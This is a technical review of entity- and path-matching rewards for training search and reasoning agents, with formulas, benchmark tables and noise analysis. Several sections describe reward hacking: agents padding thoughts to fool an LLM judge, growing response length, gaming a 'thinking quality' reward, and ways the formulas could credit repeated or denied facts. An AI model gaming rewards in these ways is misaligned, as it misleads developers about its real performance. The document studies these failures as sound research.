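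The choice of replacement names probably accounts for much of the difference. He and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the relation from names alone, then used it to select replacements that revealed as little as possible about the relation. Mensah and colleagues replaced the names with entities from Wikipedia without such a filter. The drop also depended on the subject matter, as LUKE lost only 1.6 points on a dataset of financial text.

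Complete masking did poorly in tests by Mensah and colleagues. It lowered LUKE's score on the original TACRED sentences to 63.6, and the masked model scored below the ordinary one even on sentences with replaced names, at 61.7. Methods that weaken the influence of names without deleting them did better. For example, He and colleagues trained LUKE to give similar predictions when the names in a sentence changed, and gave less weight to examples that the names made easy. This raised its score on sentences with replaced names from 44.4 to 62.4 and lowered its score on the original sentences by about one point. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had found earlier, in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, that training on deliberately difficult examples can also help.

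LUKE is a classifier, but many developers now ask a general language model which relation a sentence states. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested five small open models this way on pairs of opposite relations, such as "child" and "father". They also tested the models with names replaced by invented ones, so that Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez, and with names replaced by placeholders. On sentences from a dataset called FewRel, the average score fell from 42.5 with the original names to 39.6 with invented names and 37.7 with placeholders. On a second dataset, none of the differences was statistically significant. Efeoglu and Paschke warn that these results are not direct evidence of memorisation, partly because a new name can change the meaning of a sentence. For example, replacing a man's name with a woman's could affect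 the choice between "father" and "mother".

In *Combining Distantly Supervised Models with In Context Learning*, Rathore, Faisal and colleagues (2025) tested models on 538 of the sentences that Gao and colleagues relabelled. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI released in 2024, scored a micro F1 of 56 without any training on the task, while the best earlier model trained by distant supervision scored 43. Training on the automatic labels still helped Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, which scored 24 without training on the task and 55 with it. Rathore and colleagues did not mask or replace names, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the improvement came from reading the sentence.

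In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) examined newer models on the related task of listing the hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and techniques involved in a cyberattack described in a long report. The models found most of the right names but added many wrong ones. Other language models judged a sample of 360 of the names listed by two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. After weighting to represent the full output, 65.6% were background mentions, 19.9% were relevant names missing from the answer key, and 1.2% had no support in the text. GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, was no more reliable, and almost all of the vulnerabilities it wrongly listed also appeared somewhere in the report.

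These models rarely invented names, but they often treated entities that were only mentioned in a report as involved in the attack. BERT made a different mistake about Schnitzler, giving the wrong relation between two entities that the sentence did connect. A check that only looks for names would miss both mistakes. The answer key makes the models in Qian's study look worse than they were, because it lists only the main entities of each attack.

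Language models can do much better when they choose which facts to extract. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research agent that builds a knowledge graph from the web pages it reads. The developers judged 2.4% of the 6,014 triples from its first round to be faulty, including 1.48% that the evidence did not directly state. This is far below the error rates of distant supervision, but the agent can skip unclear cases, whereas a classifier must classify every pair. However, *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) reports that T5, a Google language model, assigned relations to unrelated pairs more often than it missed real ones.

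Masking has also been used in pretraining. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which most names were replaced. The masking software missed 10–13% of mentions, but the models still scored near chance on factual questions when they had no documents to consult. Such a model would be very unlikely to know where Schnitzler was born, so it would have to rely on the sentence.

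### How held-out scores concealed the shortcuts

On the automatic test, BERT's conclusion about Schnitzler's birthplace counts as correct, because the label makes the same error. Human labels remove this advantage, and Gao and colleagues found that they also changed the order of some well-known systems. The table gives AUC:

| System | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| RESIDE | 33.4 | 35.8 |
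| Reinforcement-learning denoiser | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| Attention model | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| BGWA | 31.0 | 47.8 |

RESIDE, which adds outside information such as alternative names for relations, ranked first on automatic labels and last on human ones. Its 2.4-point lead over BGWA, a system that weighs individual words and sentences, became a 12-point deficit. Gao and colleagues suspect that both systems had overfitted to cues from the entities, because both use entity types as extra input. The denoiser, which uses reinforcement learning to filter out doubtful training sentences, led the attention model, which gives such sentences less weight, by 0.4 points on automatic labels and trailed it by 1.7 on human ones. Without margins of error, gaps that small are weak evidence that either system is better.

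The two columns also cover different sentences. The automatic test set has 157,859, nearly all labelled as stating no relation, and the human one has 9,744, so the higher scores in the second column don't mean the systems are better than people thought. Gao and colleagues also scored BERT and the attention model on the same examples with both sets of labels. Among the most confident predictions, BERT clearly beat the attention model on the automatic labels but was clearly behind it on the human ones. Since only the labels differed, this is the best evidence that the automatic test was rewarding a shortcut.

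BERT remained the better model overall, though its lead over the attention model in micro F1 shrank from 12.5 points to 6.4. On a second dataset, made from Wikipedia and tested with human labels, BERT reached an AUC of 90.0, against 78.1 for the best convolutional network.

Other studies found smaller changes in the rankings. Zhu and colleagues compared systems in three settings, depending on whether training and testing used single sentences or bags. Testing against human labels lowered the F1 of the sentence-trained systems by about 15 points. But in each setting only one pair of neighbouring systems changed places, and they were never more than 2.3 points apart. Zhu and colleagues also showed that a small human check can mislead. One system's 50 most confident predictions were 94% correct, but they covered only 5 of the 21 relations.

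Li and colleagues found that the automatic test could make a system look worse than it was. They checked an attention model's 300 most confident predictions by hand and found that 91% were correct. Only 69% counted as correct under the automatic labels, mainly because true facts missing from the knowledge base were marked as errors.

Any system can be marked wrong for finding a true fact that the knowledge base lacks, so these gaps lower scores without necessarily changing the ranking much. False positives in the test labels raise the scores of systems that make the same mistakes as the labelling rule. A held-out test can therefore score every system too low and still rank the models that rely most on names too high.

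Active testing, the method that Li and colleagues proposed, corrects the score with a limited amount of human checking. It estimates the probability $p$ that each unchecked prediction is true, using the automatic label and the model's confidence, and then selects the pairs that people should check next. Suppose the aim is to measure precision among the top $K$ predictions. If a check shows that a prediction is true, the estimate rises by $(1-p)/K$. If it is false, the estimate falls by $p/K$. The expected change is

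$$p \cdot \frac{1-p}{K} + (1-p) \cdot \frac{p}{K} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{K}$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half, so people check the most doubtful predictions first. After 100 such checks, the estimate for the top 300 was 83.4%, much closer to the true 91% than the automatic figure.

The estimate of $p$ assumes that, among true facts and among false ones, the automatic label doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A model that has learned the labelling rule's false positives breaks this assumption, because it is most confident where the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues limited the problem by treating all the positive pairs as already checked, so their method mainly corrected for missing facts. It barely changed the ranking of the eight systems they applied it to. The exceptions were two denoisers, including the reinforcement-learning system that Gao and colleagues later found to be slightly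 worse than the attention model.

### Predictions for more capable policies

None of these experiments trained a policy with a reward, but they suggest that a more capable policy may rely more on entity identity. A large model already associates Schnitzler with Vienna, so it can name both without finding a page that connects them and still get the same entity coverage reward. A weaker model may have to search for the names and could learn something useful from the search.

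The evidence for this prediction is mixed. BERT made more confident errors than a smaller network when both trained on automatic labels, but on TACRED the smaller network depended more on names. The difference may lie in the labels. Human annotators labeled TACRED by reading its sentences, so a model that could understand context gained by using it. Automatic labels depend only on the entity pair, so a model gains just as much by remembering names. If that is right, greater capability would make the problem worse under a reward that checks only names, and might make it better under one that checks claims. Someone could test this by training policies of several sizes with the same reward, then replacing the entities in the questions and source documents with invented ones. Performance should drop more for a policy that relied on memory than for one that learned to search.

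The other prediction is that a test using the same rule as the reward will miss the problem. Suppose training raises average entity coverage on new questions from 60% to 80%, while the share of responses whose claims the sources support falls from 50% to 45%. A developer who measured only coverage would report a large improvement. New questions would not help, just as new sentences did not help in held-out evaluation. Comparing final answers with trusted ones would catch false answers, but not a Schnitzler case, in which the answer is true and the cited page doesn't support it. To find those cases, a person or a separate checker has to read the claim alongside its source.

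## How rewards based on entity matching are computed

Developers who build a training question from a chain of facts already have a list of the entities that link the question to its answer. Since October 2025, several research groups have used such lists to compute rewards. They count names in similar ways but disagree about whether to credit all rollouts, only those with wrong answers, or only those with right ones. That choice strongly affects how much reward a policy can get by naming entities it has learned nothing about.

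### Partial credit for near misses

Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab developed Entity-aware GRPO (E-GRPO) to fix a weakness of GRPO with search agents. One of their examples asks who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*. Under GRPO, a rollout that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director earns zero, the same as a rollout that misunderstands the question. E-GRPO gives the first rollout part of the reward.

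The reference entities come from the programs that write the questions. One program takes a random walk through a knowledge graph, selects a small part of it, and has a language model write a question that describes some of the details vaguely. Another starts from a simple question and repeatedly replaces names with facts about them or with broader terms. For example, one question asks for a naval officer who led a polar expedition aboard a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international scientific initiative, and received a high honour from a British geographical society. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, and the reference entities are Tegetthoff, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal.

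The match rate $\gamma_i$ of rollout *i* is the share of reference entities that appear in the agent's thoughts, the free text it writes before each search or page visit. A name counts only if the full phrase appears as an exact string. E-GRPO divides each match rate by the highest one in the group, so that the best rollout scores 1:

$$\hat{\gamma}_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\max_j \gamma_j}$$

If no rollout matches anything, every normalised rate is zero. The reward is then

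$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ \alpha\,\hat{\gamma}_i & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout breaks the format or runs too long} \end{cases}$$

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, usually 0.3.

The count covers only the agent's thoughts because search results often contain entities that the agent then ignores. When Zhao and colleagues also counted names in the results, many more failed rollouts had high match rates. They also argue that normalisation keeps irrelevant entries in the list from affecting the reward. An entry that no rollout mentions lowers every match rate by the same factor, which normalisation cancels.

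Normalisation does not help when the list omits an entity on another valid route to the answer. But a rollout that takes that route still earns the full reward if its answer is right, so these false negatives can only reduce the partial credit that failed rollouts earn.

To test the idea before training, Zhao and colleagues ran an existing search agent eight times on each question in a sample. The correct rollouts had a higher average match rate than the failed ones on 1,939 questions and a lower one on 487. These counts don't show how large the differences were. Some of the correlation may also arise because an agent that has found the answer tends to go back over the clues, naming more of the entities as it does. In the Weyprecht example, the successful agent's last thought lists all three reference entities while explaining why the answer fits.

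E-GRPO rewards matched entity names only when the answer is wrong. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a failed rollout with many matches is more worth imitating than a failed rollout with few. Training experiments address that question more directly.

Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned each model to imitate 11,000 sample rollouts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, using either ordinary GRPO or E-GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to search an offline copy of Wikipedia averaged 60.2% on seven question-answering benchmarks after fine-tuning, 61.4% after GRPO and 64.2% after E-GRPO. When the same models searched the live web, the GRPO model averaged 66.2% and the E-GRPO model 67.8%.

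The researchers also trained models on the live web and tested them on four benchmarks that require longer research. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model and one with 30 billion:

| Benchmark | 7B, GRPO | 7B, E-GRPO | 30B, GRPO | 30B, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 | 36.9 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
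| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

E-GRPO did better in all eight comparisons, but several of the margins are tiny and the results have no error bars. The GAIA test used 103 questions, so the larger model's gain there is one question.

The improvement was bigger when the agent had three attempts. The smaller model correctly answered 44.7% of the GAIA questions at least once after fine-tuning, the same share after GRPO, and 51.5% after E-GRPO. During the larger model's training, E-GRPO also led to fewer searches and page visits per rollout.

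### Why the weight cancels when every answer is wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested different values of α on four benchmarks. Scores rose as α went from 0 to 0.3, then fell on most benchmarks at 0.5. They suggest that a large bonus distracts the model from getting the final answer right, and the advantage formula shows where that can happen.

In a group where every answer is wrong, each reward is α times a normalised match rate. The group's mean is therefore α times the mean rate $\bar{\gamma}$, and its standard deviation is α times the standard deviation of the rates, $s_\gamma$. Ignoring the small constant ε,

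$$A_i = \frac{\alpha\hat{\gamma}_i - \alpha\bar{\gamma}}{\alpha s_\gamma} = \frac{\hat{\gamma}_i - \bar{\gamma}}{s_\gamma}$$

and α has disappeared. For four wrong rollouts with match rates of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.415:

| Match rate | Reward at α = 0.3 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Advantage at either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
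| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +1.51 |

A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages, but a weight of zero would make them all zero. In such a group, entity matching alone determines which text becomes more likely. The wrong answer that names every entity has an advantage of +1.51, nearly as large as the +1.73 that a single correct answer among four gets under ordinary GRPO.

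Dividing by the group's best match rate makes no difference here either, because that factor cancels in the same way. If the four rollouts had matched 0%, 0%, 5% and 10% of the list, their advantages would be unchanged.

When questions are hard, many groups contain no correct answer. If each rollout has a 10% chance of being right, this happens in about 43% of groups of eight. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from these groups, which is the main argument for partial credit.

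The weight does matter when at least one answer is right. Suppose a group of eight has one correct rollout, one wrong rollout that names every entity, and six wrong ones that name none. Under ordinary GRPO, the wrong rollout that names every entity has an advantage of −0.38. With α at 0.3, its advantage is +0.41, so training makes it more likely even though the group contains a correct answer. With α at 0.5, its advantage rises to +0.90. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 directly affects only groups with both right and wrong answers, so the fall in scores at 0.5 must have begun in those groups.

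### The same credit when a model writes its own questions

In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same reward to self-play, in which a model writes questions in one role and answers them in another. A question might come from the Wikidata path Einstein → ETH Zurich → Zurich → Switzerland → Bern, with Bern as the answer and the other four entities as waypoints. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.3 times its normalised share of waypoints, which the researchers call the waypoint coverage reward.

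The method beat plain self-play on average in all nine model configurations that Wu and colleagues tried. However, it also shows the question writer the path, which improves the questions, so waypoint coverage may not account for the whole gain. With the Qwen3-8B model, they added the two changes one at a time. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 54.9 with plain self-play to 55.2 when the question writer saw the path, then to 56.1 with waypoint coverage. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.1 or 0.2, so the 0.9-point gain from waypoint coverage is small but probably real.

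The correlation between waypoint coverage and answer correctness was near zero or negative early in training and later rose to only 0.16. Wu and colleagues add that coverage may partly reflect how long a rollout is or how much it searches. Names may have the most influence early in training, when they are least informative, because groups with no correct answer are probably most common then.

Training still improved the model. The bad early updates may have done little damage, or the reward may have taught the model something useful besides naming the right entities, such as searching more. Wu and colleagues found more searches per rollout, although E-GRPO reduced them.

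The choice of weight hardly mattered in this system. Average scores at weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 differed by at most 0.3 points, and the 0.3 weight scored highest. That would make sense if waypoint coverage had most of its effect in groups where every answer was wrong, but the test wasn't designed to check this.

### A path reward added to every answer

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, add credit for entities whether or not the answer is right. They train on multiple-choice medical questions that a language model wrote from paths of one to three triples in a medical knowledge graph. The length of a path is its number of hops. The total reward for a response has two parts, $R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{path}}$. The answer part is 0.1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The path part is

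$$R_{\text{path}} = \phi \cdot \min\left(1.2\,c + 0.3\,h,\ 1.5\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the path's entities that the reasoning mentions, $h$ is 1 if the reasoning matches at least two of them and 0 otherwise, and φ is a factor that shrinks the reward when the text repeats itself.

The two-match rule, the repetition factor and the cap are meant to discourage easy matches, but they do less than the description suggests. Kansal and Jha call the two-match rule a requirement, but in the formula it is only a bonus, so a single match still earns credit. The cap has no effect because 1.2 and 0.3 add up to 1.5. The repetition factor penalises repeated statements, but a policy could avoid the penalty by listing each name once.

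Without a repetition penalty, the published constants give these totals:

| | No coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong answer | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Under both the formula and the printed training procedure, wrong answers also receive the path reward, so a wrong answer with full coverage earns 0.5, while a correct answer with no coverage earns 0.1. A wrong answer earns more than a correct one with no coverage once it covers more than two thirds of the path. At equal coverage, a correct answer always earns 1.1 more, so the policy gains nothing by being wrong on purpose, but it could learn to name entities at the expense of getting the answer right.

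Kansal and Jha sample only two rollouts per question, which changes the effect of the constants. When the two rewards differ, each is half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the higher-scoring rollout always has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close the scores are. If one response is wrong with full coverage and the other is correct with none, the wrong one gets the +1, and training pushes the policy towards it as strongly as it would towards any higher-scoring rollout.

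This reversal is probably uncommon, because the wrong response has to cover at least two thirds more of the path than the correct one, and two responses to the same question from the same model tend to mention similar things. More often, both responses will be right or both wrong, and coverage alone will determine which gets the higher reward.

### What the path reward added

The trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 83.6% of 3,675 held-out questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for a version that was only fine-tuned. The gap was 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although the training questions had at most three hops. Kansal and Jha credit the path reward with teaching the model to combine facts.

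Their tests on a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, suggest that most of the improvement would have come from rewarding correct answers:

| Reward used after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Correct answers only | 79.5% |
| Correct answers, with a larger penalty for wrong ones | 79.5% |
| Path and correct answers | 68.0% |
| Path and correct answers, with the larger penalty | 82.2% |
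| All the rewards they tried, combined | 55.2% |

The path-only reward raised accuracy by more than eight points without using the answer, which is strong evidence that an association-based reward can help. But a reward based only on the answer worked just as well, and adding the path reward to the best answer-only version raised accuracy by a further 2.7 points.

It is also strange that path credit worked well alone but badly when combined with a simple reward for correct answers. Kansal and Jha say this combination can be unstable. If small changes in the reward can move accuracy by more than ten points, a difference of 2.7 points is weak evidence without repeated runs.

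Without fine-tuning, adding path credit to the answer reward lowered scores by 1.8 to 3.3 points at each of the three amounts of training data tested. Path credit may only be useful once a model knows enough facts to connect the names correctly.

Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding similarity to an expert trace, a reference explanation written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They divided the number of distinct words the two texts shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. An irrelevant word lowers this score but not path coverage, because the path alone fixes the denominator of coverage. They rejected similarity because it encouraged the model to imitate the expert's style. Without fine-tuning, however, similarity beat path coverage at two of the three training sizes.

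Another reward, for "thinking quality", was rejected because models exploited it. Models earned half of the reward for writing more than 20 characters of reasoning, and the rest for using words such as "therefore" and numbered lists.

### Credit for repeating the question

Kansal and Jha describe two ways of counting matches. In the main text, they compare words from the reasoning with words that represent the path's entities, while their printed procedure extracts whole triples and checks them against the path. *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) reuses the formula and its constants, and counts the words that make up the entity names.

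The reward can change a great deal depending on whether it counts individual words or complete entity names. One of Fonseka and Jha's questions comes from a triple in which delayed gastric emptying is a finding associated with gastroparesis, a stomach disorder. The question describes a patient without naming the disorder, and the correct option begins "Markedly reduced gastric emptying". The two entity names contain four different words, and a response that only copies the option matches two of them, "gastric" and "emptying". It therefore has half coverage and receives a path reward of 0.9. If only complete names counted, it would match nothing and receive no path reward.

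In Kansal and Jha's sample responses, the model discusses all four options before choosing one. Such a response would contain words from the correct option even if the model then chose another.

Suppose the question names the first entity in a path and one of the options names the last. A response that repeats both would cover all of a one-hop path, two thirds of a two-hop path and half of a three-hop path, and receive path rewards of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9. Repetition should usually bring lower rewards than these, because many of the questions describe a disease without naming it. Someone could measure the effect by scoring the question and its options as if they were a response, then subtracting their coverage from that of the real responses.

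The reward only ranks the rollouts against each other, so if both repeat the question equally, the credit for repeating it cancels. Repetition makes coverage look higher, but it affects the policy only when one rollout repeats more of the question than the other.

The entities between the two ends of a path should be a better sign of real reasoning than the ends themselves, but a model may not need them. One sample response from Kansal and Jha concerns a teenager with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The path behind the question runs through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug. The model mentioned neither and still chose the right answer, reasoning that anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. A response that also mentioned hydroxycarbamide for no reason would have scored higher on coverage.

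E-GRPO should be less exposed to agents restating the question, because its questions deliberately hide the names. An agent that repeats "a vessel named after an Austrian admiral" gets no match for "Tegetthoff". Waypoint coverage falls somewhere in between, since its list includes the entity at the start of the path, which the question may name.

### Credit only for correct answers

Two later papers from the same Princeton group make the path reward conditional on a correct answer, a rule they call gating. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, pay 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then add up to 0.8 for coverage if the answer is correct. They argue that a model should not get partial credit for mentioning relevant concepts on the way to a wrong conclusion. Their path reward is

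$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\left((0.8\,c + 0.3\,h)\cdot\phi,\ 0.8\right)$$

with the same symbols as before. The cap does have an effect here. A response with no repetition and at least two matches reaches it at 62.5% coverage, so naming the rest of the path earns nothing more.

The printed algorithm leaves out the gate that the text describes. Even without the gate, a wrong answer could not outscore a correct one with these constants. A wrong answer could earn at most −0.2, while a correct answer with no coverage earns 1, or 0 if it also incurs the maximum length penalty.

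Fonseka and Jha combine the gate with the constants from the original path reward, so a correct answer earns between 0.1 and 1.6 and a wrong one always earns −1. They credit Stephen and Jha with showing that the gate makes training more stable, but that paper's main results include no run without the gate.

Because of the gate, when every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal (apart from any length penalty) and the policy learns nothing from that group. E-GRPO addresses this problem. When every answer is right, the correctness reward cancels out and coverage alone determines the advantages.

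That second situation may be very common in the experiments by Fonseka and Jha, who also sample two responses per question. Their fine-tuned models already answered 96% to 98% of one-hop questions correctly. If each response had a 95% chance of being right, both would be right about 90% of the time, and the policy would mostly be learning to name more of the path. This might improve its reasoning or only add names to its explanations.

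Stephen and Jha report that reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on questions of three to five hops from 87.3% to 89.5%. Fonseka and Jha found that it added 0.1 to 1.2 points for ordinary fine-tuned models and 1.3 to 3.3 points for models whose gaps in one-hop knowledge they had first repaired. These comparisons don't include an answer-only reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding the path.

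### Credit for the relation as well

All of these rewards omit the relation, the part of a triple that distant supervision assumed. *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the relation. It gives a model a question and part of a knowledge graph, and rewards the model for the share of triples on the correct path that appear in its reasoning. A triple counts if its subject, relation and object all appear as exact strings anywhere in the reasoning. The method multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward for the final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

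To find the correct path, a program first searches the graph for every short path from the entities in the question to the answer. Many of these paths connect the right entities through irrelevant relations, much like the false matches in distant supervision, so a language model discards the paths that don't fit the question.

After training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions in the CWQ benchmark. GPT-5 correctly answered 74.1%, given the same questions and graphs. Llama's training included fine-tuning and a reward for correct answers as well as the triple reward, so we can't tell from this comparison how much matching relations contributed.

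Requiring the relation to appear along with the two entities rules out some false positives, but the three strings don't have to be in the same sentence. Reasoning that mentions Schnitzler in one place, "born in" in another and Vienna in a third would count as stating the triple. The model could also copy all three strings from the graph in its prompt.

### Which Schnitzler responses each reward can tell apart

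The three responses about Arthur Schnitzler show what each design misses. Suppose the question asks where he was born, the reference entities are Schnitzler and Vienna, the relation is "born in", and a grader accepts only the birth response as a correct answer. The table applies each formula directly to the responses, with no penalties for length or repetition, and $w$ is the weight of the triple reward:

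| Reward | Born in Vienna | Set a story in Vienna | Not born in Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GRPO and waypoint coverage | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kansal and Jha | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stephen and Jha | 1.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Fonseka and Jha | 1.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Explore-on-Graph | 1 + $w$ | 0 | $w$ |

Every design ranks the birth response first, but only because the grader has checked the answer. The rewards that count names give the story response and the denial the same score. Explore-on-Graph scores the denial higher than the story response, because "not born in Vienna" contains the words "born in". If the relation were named "place of birth" in the graph, neither the birth response nor the denial would match it.

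The designs differ less when the three statements are part of the reasoning and the final answer is the same each time. E-GRPO and waypoint coverage then give all three statements equal credit, but only if the answer is wrong. The gated rewards do so only if the answer is right, and the original path reward of Kansal and Jha does so in both cases. Explore-on-Graph can reject the story statement but still cannot distinguish the birth statement from the denial. It is therefore the only design that would reward a correct answer less for resting on the story statement than for resting on the birth statement.

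Stephen and Jha found this kind of error in their trained model, which sometimes named the right entities but gave the wrong relation. For instance, it described one part of the nervous system as inhibiting another when the first only modulates the second. They did not count these errors, which they attribute to overlapping relations in their graph. Their path reward could not have corrected them because it counts only the entities.

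### Exploitation that researchers observed and exploitation that the formulas allow

The clearest report of a policy exploiting entity credit comes from an early version of E-GRPO, in which Zhao and colleagues used a language model to decide which entities a rollout had mentioned. The agent learned to pad its thoughts with wordy phrases that sounded relevant but did not contain the entities, and the judge gave it credit anyway. They give no figures for how often this happened. Exact string matching stopped this, since a phrase without the entity's name earns no credit.

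Stephen and Jha say that the policy also commonly fails by writing longer and longer responses, which happen to mention more of the path. They subtract up to 1 from the reward of long responses to prevent this, but do not report how much longer the responses became without the penalty. Kansal and Jha likewise report exploitation of their thinking-quality reward without measuring it. They did measure a collapse in accuracy, to 55.2%, when they combined all their rewards, but they suggest that conflicts between the rewards could also have caused it.

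The formulas could also reward a policy for listing likely names, mentioning true but irrelevant facts, or denying the fact it is supposed to state. Under the original path reward, a wrong answer that names the whole path could score higher than a correct one that names none of it. These experiments did not measure whether these problems occur.

The training curves for E-GRPO are evidence against large-scale exploitation of the reward. If the agent had mostly learned to mention entity names just to earn reward, its match rate should have risen while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Instead, both rose, and accuracy was higher than under ordinary GRPO. The agent could still have exploited the reward to a lesser extent while improving overall.

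The Weyprecht question shows how hard it can be to recognise. In a failed rollout, the agent was investigating Julius von Payer, who led the expedition with Weyprecht. It decided to check whether Payer had won an honour "such as" the Founder's Medal or the Patron's Medal, and so matched a reference entity by guessing about the wrong man. It had also named the Tegetthoff, so it matched two of the three reference entities. If another wrong rollout in its group had matched all three, E-GRPO would have given this one a reward of 0.2.

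That agent came from a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it had no reason to name the medal for credit. The successful agent named the medal before confirming who won it, then opened Weyprecht's biography to check. Guessing a name and looking it up is a sensible way to search, but exact matching rewards the guess whether or not the agent checks it. To separate checked guesses from unchecked ones, someone could record when each matched name first appears in a thought, whether a search result had already contained it, and whether the agent later found a page that supported the guess. If training made unchecked guesses more common, that would be direct evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the reward.

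## Random reward errors and errors a policy can learn to trigger

Every reward in the previous section can give credit for a wrong or unsupported claim. The harm depends largely on whether the policy can learn what triggers these errors. If it can't, they mostly slow training, and we can calculate the slowdown with simple algebra. But if the policy can learn the triggers, the error rate changes during training, so a rate measured beforehand may be a poor guide to the final result.

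### How errors shrink the training signal

Suppose the oracle reward $r^*$ is 1 for a right rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and the actual reward $r$ is also 1 or 0 but contains random errors. A wrong rollout earns 1 with probability $\rho^+$, the false positive rate. A right rollout earns 1 with probability $1 - \rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false negative rate. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

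The expected reward is the false positive rate plus J times the true reward. J, or Youden's index, is the share of correct rollouts that receive the reward minus the share of incorrect rollouts that do. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 if both kinds of rollout receive the reward equally often, and negative if incorrect rollouts receive it more often.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share π of the rollouts is right, the average in a large group is $\rho^+ + J\pi$. Subtracting this from the expected reward cancels the false positive rate and leaves $J(r^* - \pi)$, which is J times the signal from a perfect check. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected training update shrinks by exactly the factor J in a version of GRPO that omits the standard deviation. GRPO itself divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor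 somewhat.

For example, suppose 30% of a policy's rollouts make a claim that the sources support, and an entity reward pays 1 for 90% of those rollouts and for 40% of the rest. Out of 100 rollouts, it pays 27 supported ones and 28 unsupported ones. Its precision is 27 / 55, or about 49%, so most of the rollouts it rewards are wrong. But J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and supported rollouts still come out ahead on average:

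| | Average advantage, perfect check | Average advantage, entity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supported rollouts | +1.53 | +0.70 |
| Unsupported rollouts | −0.65 | −0.30 |

The entity reward gives about 46% of the signal that a perfect check would. This is slightly less than J because the errors also raise the standard deviation of the rewards, from 0.458 to 0.497. Precision is a poor guide to whether training will move in the right direction because it depends on how many rollouts were right to begin with, whereas J does not as long as the errors are random.

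The analysis so far doesn't depend on why 40% of the unsupported rollouts were rewarded. If the errors are random, they change each time the policy writes the same text, so no kind of unsupported text keeps an advantage over any other. Suppose instead that the reward function rewards exactly the rollouts that name the reference entities. The averages in the table stay the same, but every rollout that names the entities has an advantage of +0.90, supported or not, and every rollout that doesn't has −1.11. Training therefore makes the policy name the entities more often.

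Once the policy names the entities every time, the reward is always 1, up from an average of 0.55. The false positive rate is 100%, and J and every advantage are zero. The policy therefore stops learning, and the share of its claims that are supported stays at 30%, or whatever it had reached by then.

### What the sign of J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors should do over a long training run. In the simplest version of their model, a policy answers a single prompt, with probability $p$ of answering wrongly. For a very large group of rollouts and small updates, $p$ changes at the rate

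$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, there is no systematic change, and when it is below zero, wrong answers take over. If the policy never answers correctly, $p$ is 1 and stays there, because there is nothing right to reinforce.

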